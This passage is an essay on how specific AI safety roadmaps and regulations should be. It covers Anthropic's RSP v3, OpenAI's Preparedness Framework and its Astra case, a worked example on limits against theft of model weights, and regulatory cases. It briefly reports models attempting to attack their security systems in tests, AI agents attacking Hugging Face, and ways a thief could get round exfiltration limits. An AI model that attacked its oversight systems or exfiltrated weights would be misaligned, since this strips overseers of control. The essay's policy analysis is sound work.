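That question divides Anthropic's critics from Karnofsky. Two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wrote that their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report concluding that the risk is too high but justifying the release would not have the same effect.

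Karnofsky replies that nobody designed these policies to make one company stop while others carried on. He expects rivals would see a pause as an opportunity, and the public would think Anthropic alarmist because the evidence of danger would be ambiguous. He also points out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, though he accepts that the company gave many people the impression of a firm promise. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they eventually took a more positive view. They prefer an honest plan to a promise the company would not keep, and think the roadmap makes the company's progress easier to judge.

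Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the policy has to happen before Anthropic can release a model. He also wants the company to commit to keeping the practical ability to pause or restrict its models. Karnofsky's reply does not really address this second point. He accepts that pausing unilaterally might one day be right and has written a private document about when. But a company that might need to pause has good reason to prepare for it, even if it refuses to promise when it will do so.

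The critics also object that Anthropic judges its own performance, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". Much of the new policy requires a "strong argument" that a risk is low, and Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong enough. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough, and he doubts that anyone would trust every other developer with the same freedom.

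Karnofsky answers that outside review is still an experiment. Reviewers would see secret information and could damage the company with an unfair verdict, and many qualified people have social or financial ties to its staff. Anthropic has been trying out reviews anyway. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to require a review and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from its public report. Reviewers examine the risk report, which must mention missed roadmap goals, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that a goal marked "completed" was in fact completed.

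Karnofsky admits that the policy cannot force a company to write a good roadmap. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' roadmaps and pressure the companies with poor ones. So far the roadmaps would be hard to compare, because their goals depend on what each company finds achievable. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its goals.

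### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team assigned to this work, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and use many copies of it to do the remaining research.

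OpenAI's plan had a target date and a budget but no measurable test of success. The company said only that a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced other researchers. The team did find narrower questions it could answer by measurement. In one experiment, it used a weak model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that surpasses them, and measured how much of its full ability the stronger model showed.

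Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Press reports said that the team never received the promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, but no longer had a group with the goal of working out how to align superintelligent AI within four years.

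If the team lacked the computing power to do its work, a better test of success would not have saved it. A budget is easy to measure, but OpenAI did not publish regular figures, so outsiders could not use them to check whether it was keeping its promise. If Anthropic followed the GovAI suggestion, it would need to publish what it actually spent.

### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first published its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

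A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The threshold is high, but a specialist can test for it by giving the model real software to attack.

The safeguards are much less specific. For the High level, the framework refers to an appendix for the standard. For Critical, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI described safeguards for the nearer level and left those for the further level until later, but it added an instruction to stop.

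OpenAI had to use this part of the framework in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

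It is unclear whether OpenAI did what the framework required. It continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, so it did not halt all development. It could argue that the instruction did not apply while the evidence was preliminary, and that the safeguards were ready by September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

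According to the same announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra met a standard set in advance or OpenAI judged the results good enough after seeing them.

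OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pauses to the Hugging Face attack as well as to the evidence about Astra, so the framework was not their only cause. The clearest effect of the framework alone is the extra monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools because of the possible Critical rating. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so the threshold made engineers use substantially more computing power for the newly monitored work.

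The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not use Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The attack therefore came from models below the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards throughout development. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run or other use of models with tools, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

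Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe such a policy would lead any leading AI company to slow down significantly and unilaterally. OpenAI's delays do not clearly prove him wrong, because they lasted weeks and followed a real attack as well as a test result. They do show that a company can pause its largest training run while competitors continue, and later resume it. Anthropic's roadmap has no goal that would require such a pause.

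## How much detail a safety roadmap needs

OpenAI's policy has a testable threshold for its Critical cyber level but hardly defines the safeguards, so it would be misleading to call the policy simply "vague" or "specific". A roadmap can be specific about at least six things:

- the function required, meaning what the system must do or prevent;
- the acceptance test that decides whether it does so;
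- the assumptions that have to be true for the plan to work;
- the party responsible for each step;
- the date by which that party must finish;
- the event that triggers a revision of the plan.

A plan can be precise in one respect and leave out detail in another. Anthropic's data retention goal had an exact date but no test of whether misuse became easier to spot. The A320's braking logic specified an exact function but relied on an unwritten assumption.

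### Making one goal exact

Suppose an AI company starts with the goal that nobody can steal its model's weights, which fill one terabyte (a million megabytes). It then adds detail to that goal one step at a time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the plan states | What engineers gain | Attacks the exact version no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may steal the weights | Nothing to build yet | None, since the goal covers every kind of theft |
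| The attacker is a group of ten outside criminals with six months to spend | They can list the group's likely methods and rehearse them | Attacks by states, larger groups or employees |
| No more than one megabyte a second may leave the network that holds the weights | A figure to build to, and a minimum time for the theft | Carrying out a drive, stealing a backup kept elsewhere, or training a copy on the model's answers |
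| Staff must detect and stop any theft over the network within a day | A time limit for the alarm and for the people who answer it | Thefts by someone who can use part of the file |
| Testers try 20 times to send out a dummy file, and staff must stop every attempt within a day | A result that an outsider can check | Methods the testers did not try, such as sending the file very slowly |

At one megabyte a second, copying the whole file takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If staff stop the transfer after a day, the thief has

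share copied = rate × time ÷ size of file = 1 × 86,400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8.6%

The two measures depend on each other. If nobody notices a theft, the data limit only delays it. Without the limit, a connection carrying a gigabyte a second could move the whole file in 17 minutes, long before anyone had to answer the alarm.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that the company should write down. If the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size, copying it takes 2.9 days. If the network has ten outside connections and the limit applies to each one separately, a full copy takes 28 hours. A thief who did both would finish in about seven hours, with every connection still within the limit. An administrator whose account controls both the limit and the alarm could switch off both, which is another common-cause failure.

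Answers to customers have to leave the network too. If they share the connection and average two kilobytes each, the limit allows 500 answers a second. A company whose business grew tenfold would want to raise the limit to 10 megabytes a second, and a thief could then copy 86% of the file in a day. The plan should therefore require someone to redo the calculation whenever traffic grows, compression improves or the network gets a new connection. It should also name that person and set a date for the first test.

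Even if staff stopped all 20 attempts, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that they catch at least 86% of attempts like those. The company also needs to keep the original sentence at the top of the plan. Without it, an engineer could comply with every detailed clause and still send an unencrypted backup by van.

### The argument for more detail

The argument for more detail assumes that people can interpret a vague duty in more than one way. For example, Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security covered sophisticated insiders.

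The next premise is that people who must comply with a roadmap will tend to settle on a convenient reading of it, often sincerely, because they also bear the burden of complying. This tendency is strongest where a strict reading would delay a product or make it more expensive.

The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot correct a builder's self-serving reading in time. A regulator or a court can impose its own reading, and a builder who fears this may be cautious from the start. But courts usually rule after the harm is done, and a regulator can correct a reading only if its staff understand the technology better than the builder expects.

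If all three premises hold, the roadmap needs more detail where people interpret it differently. Extra detail elsewhere doesn't help. For example, a deadline for ASL-3 security would not have settled which employees the standard covered.

### The argument against early detail

Opponents of early detail argue that the people writing a roadmap don't yet know what the finished system will look like, so exact clauses will lock in the wrong design. This is a good objection to clauses that specify a mechanism. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that requiring a particular technology can remove a company's incentive to look for a cheaper one that does the same job. The objection is weaker against clauses that specify a function, and weaker still against draft numbers that engineers can quickly test and replace, as NACA's engineers did with their first figures for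 flying qualities.

They also argue that detail encourages people to meet the letter of a rule rather than its purpose. In the invented example, managers who report the data rate every month may neglect the backups, for which nobody has set a figure. Supporters of detail can correctly reply that a general duty may also produce empty paperwork, as it did in the Nimrod's safety case, but this doesn't remove the problem. A better remedy is to pay some testers to try to make the system fail the original goal by any method they like, although this costs more than checking the rule.

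The last premise is that detail becomes outdated quickly. A limit designed for a one-terabyte file is wrong once the same model fits into a quarter of the space. Rule-makers can keep the binding duty general and put the numbers in a document that is easier to change, as European lift law does. Because this also makes the numbers easier to weaken, whoever may change them should have to publish the old value, the new one and the reason.

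Much of the disagreement is about how soon people discover a mistake and how much harm it has done by then. If people discover that a number is wrong only after companies have built to it for ten years, the number may do more damage than a self-serving reading of a general duty. But the self-serving reading may do more damage if its harm takes just as long to appear.

### Regulating the method, the result or the management

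Coglianese and Lazer generalize these conditions. They divide what a company does into planning, acting and producing results. A regulator can intervene at each stage by requiring companies to plan for the hazard, use a particular method, or achieve a result. They argue that the best choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure results and how similar the companies are.

| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ, or their technology keeps changing |
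|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure results cheaply | Require a method or a result | Require a result |
| Measuring results is difficult or expensive | Require a method | Require planning and good management |

Meat processing illustrates the bottom right cell. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to analyse the hazards at every stage of its process and identify the points where it could control them. For each point, the plant sets its own limit, decides how often to check it and specifies what it will do if a batch exceeds it. Inspectors can examine the plan and records and take samples.

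The government has therefore specified who must plan and what a plan must contain, while the plant supplies the functions and tests. American rules on dangerous chemicals, which followed the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, work similarly. They require companies to analyse what could go wrong, certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years.

Companies may still write a plan and do little else. A Massachusetts law required large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but it did not require them to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies will probably not follow costly plans in ways that serve the public unless regulators can make them. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that such strategies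 can do some good but are probably too unreliable to be the main means of protecting the environment.

Frontier AI as a whole seems to belong in the same cell as meat processing, because nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has not happened and the technology changes within months. But the table applies to one hazard at a time. An inspector could measure how fast data leaves a network, so a regulator could require a result for that hazard and require only planning for hazards that nobody can yet measure.

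### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand applied regulation by result to an entire industry. In the 1980s, 19 government departments administered building rules under more than 30 Acts, and local bylaws differed around the country (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002, *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*). The Building Act 1991 replaced these rules with a single code that stated the results buildings had to achieve. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to make building more innovative and efficient, and so strengthen the economy.

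The code's clause on rain, reproduced in the Department of Building and Housing's *E2 External Moisture*, requires "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". A builder could meet it by following an "acceptable solution", a detailed recipe that councils had to accept. The builder could also use an alternative if the council or a private certifier was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would comply.

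From the mid-1990s, builders put up many houses in a Mediterranean style, with flat roofs, small eaves and smooth, continuous cladding. A 1995 change to the timber standard let them use untreated pine for the frames. Rain got in around windows, balconies and roof edges. Many walls had no cavity to drain the water or let the timber dry, so the frames rotted.

*Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the leaky home failure affected at least 42,000 homes and cost at least NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly $270,000 per home. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) also reports an estimate of $23 billion for 89,000 buildings. The highest figure in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* is $33 billion, about 18% of New Zealand's annual output at the time, assuming that 110,000 homes would each cost $300,000 to repair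 or replace.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people see this as a "canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation". But the clause did exclude the leaking houses. A columnist in Building Today insists that none of them complied with the code, and Mumford agrees that buildings damaged by leaks did not. The trouble was that councils had to judge from drawings and site visits whether a wall would keep water out, years before exposure to the weather showed whether it did.

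The same code's lighting clause avoids this difficulty. building.govt.nz's *Acceptable solutions and verification methods* explains that the clause sets a minimum of 20 lux and refers to a standard method of measurement. An inspector with a light meter can check it before anyone moves in. Both clauses state a result and leave the means open, so leaving the means open can't by itself explain why the rain clause failed.

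Several other kinds of specificity were missing too:

- Nobody had properly checked the assumption that new claddings would suit the climate. The NZ Herald reports that some had accreditation from other countries but performed badly in New Zealand's weather.
- Responsibility was unclear. As Mosley recounts, the official inquiry heard that a large site could have more than 50 subcontractors and that nobody took overall charge any more.
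- No event obliged anyone to revise the rules. Mumford found no robust system for monitoring how new materials performed. In Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, the minister accepts an apology from the head of the Building Industry Authority, the regulator, for not having told him about the leaks before April 2002.

Mumford also blames a lack of expertise. The old standards committees had mostly made small changes to methods that builders had used for years. Under the new system, councils, certifiers and designers had to judge unfamiliar methods, and many did not know enough to do so.

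Liability did not fill these gaps. Mosley describes 61 townhouses built in Auckland around 2000, where investigators found serious defects in 2024. He estimates that the owners lost $26.2 million, but the law bars claims more than ten years after the work. A builder who expects leaks to appear after that has little financial reason to prevent them.

This is strong evidence that regulation by result can fail badly when nobody can judge the result in time. It does not show how much of the cost came from the wording of the code. Untreated timber made leaks far more damaging, and the government had ended the training scheme for building apprentices. Hunn and colleagues considered the Act "fundamentally sound", but recommended firmer criteria for when a council could be "satisfied on reasonable grounds". Most of the people they interviewed did not want the old rules back.

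In 2004 the government introduced a system that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, Mumford's longer study, describes as "still performance-based but more conservative". The new edition of the guidance on keeping rain out, the Department of Building and Housing's *Approved Document for New Zealand Building Code External Moisture Clause E2* (2004), has 133 figures, a table for scoring how likely a wall is to leak, and a series of water tests for cladding. The government added this detail after the damage had occurred, as happened with Appendix R after the fire at Browns Ferry. BRANZ, a building research organisation, notes that many of the details still lacked rigorous scientific or engineering data.

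### Duties without standards: the EU AI Act

The European Union wrote its AI Act much as it wrote its lift directive, putting general duties in the law and technical detail in voluntary standards. Lift makers, however, could draw on long experience and established standards, which AI developers lacked.

The Act came into force in August 2024. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to work out by April 2025 how developers could show that their systems meet this requirement, but they missed the deadline. The duties were originally going to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027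 for regulated products. In July 2026 an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The Commission's proposal would have tied the duties to the standards, but developers would not have known when to be ready, and slow work on the standards would have delayed the law. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them.

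The delay is some evidence that governments find it hard to enforce a general duty before anyone has agreed how to test for compliance. It isn't conclusive, because the Commission proposed the delay as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of its digital rules. Developers could also have complied without the standards by making their own case that their systems met the law. Many would have found that expensive and uncertain, but job applicants now have to wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

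### When each level of detail suits

The right level of detail depends on what people can measure, how much the designs vary and what a mistake would cost.

| Conditions | Suitable level of detail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what to measure, but trials are quick and most failures survivable | A general goal, with draft numbers for engineers to test | Flying qualities |
| An inspector can measure the result before anyone comes to harm | A numerical result, with the method left open | The 20-lux lighting clause |
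| Designs are alike, the hazard is familiar and the result is hard to measure | A named measure with exact dimensions | Appendix R's 20 feet between cables |
| Designs vary and the result is hard to measure | Required hazard analysis, with reviewers who can reject it and inspectors who check that the company follows it | Meat processing |
| Nobody knows how to achieve the goal | Research stages, with a stated result that would end or redirect each one | ARIA's programme |

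It is hard to set a limit for a hazard that nobody can measure well and whose first serious failure would be intolerable. Any number chosen now will probably be wrong. One answer is to set a deliberately strict provisional limit and let builders relax it by producing evidence, which the AEC did something like with its pessimistic assumption about decay heat. The builder then has to pay for gathering the missing evidence, and has a reason to do so. This works only if builders can't ignore the limit and are able to meet it. ASL-4 seems to have met neither condition.

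Before the technology exists, a company can name the person responsible for a hazard, write down its assumptions and list the events that would make it reconsider, even if it can't yet choose a pass mark. Dates are useful for work the company controls, such as building a data limit or running a test, but a capability that may arrive at any time needs an if-then commitment instead.
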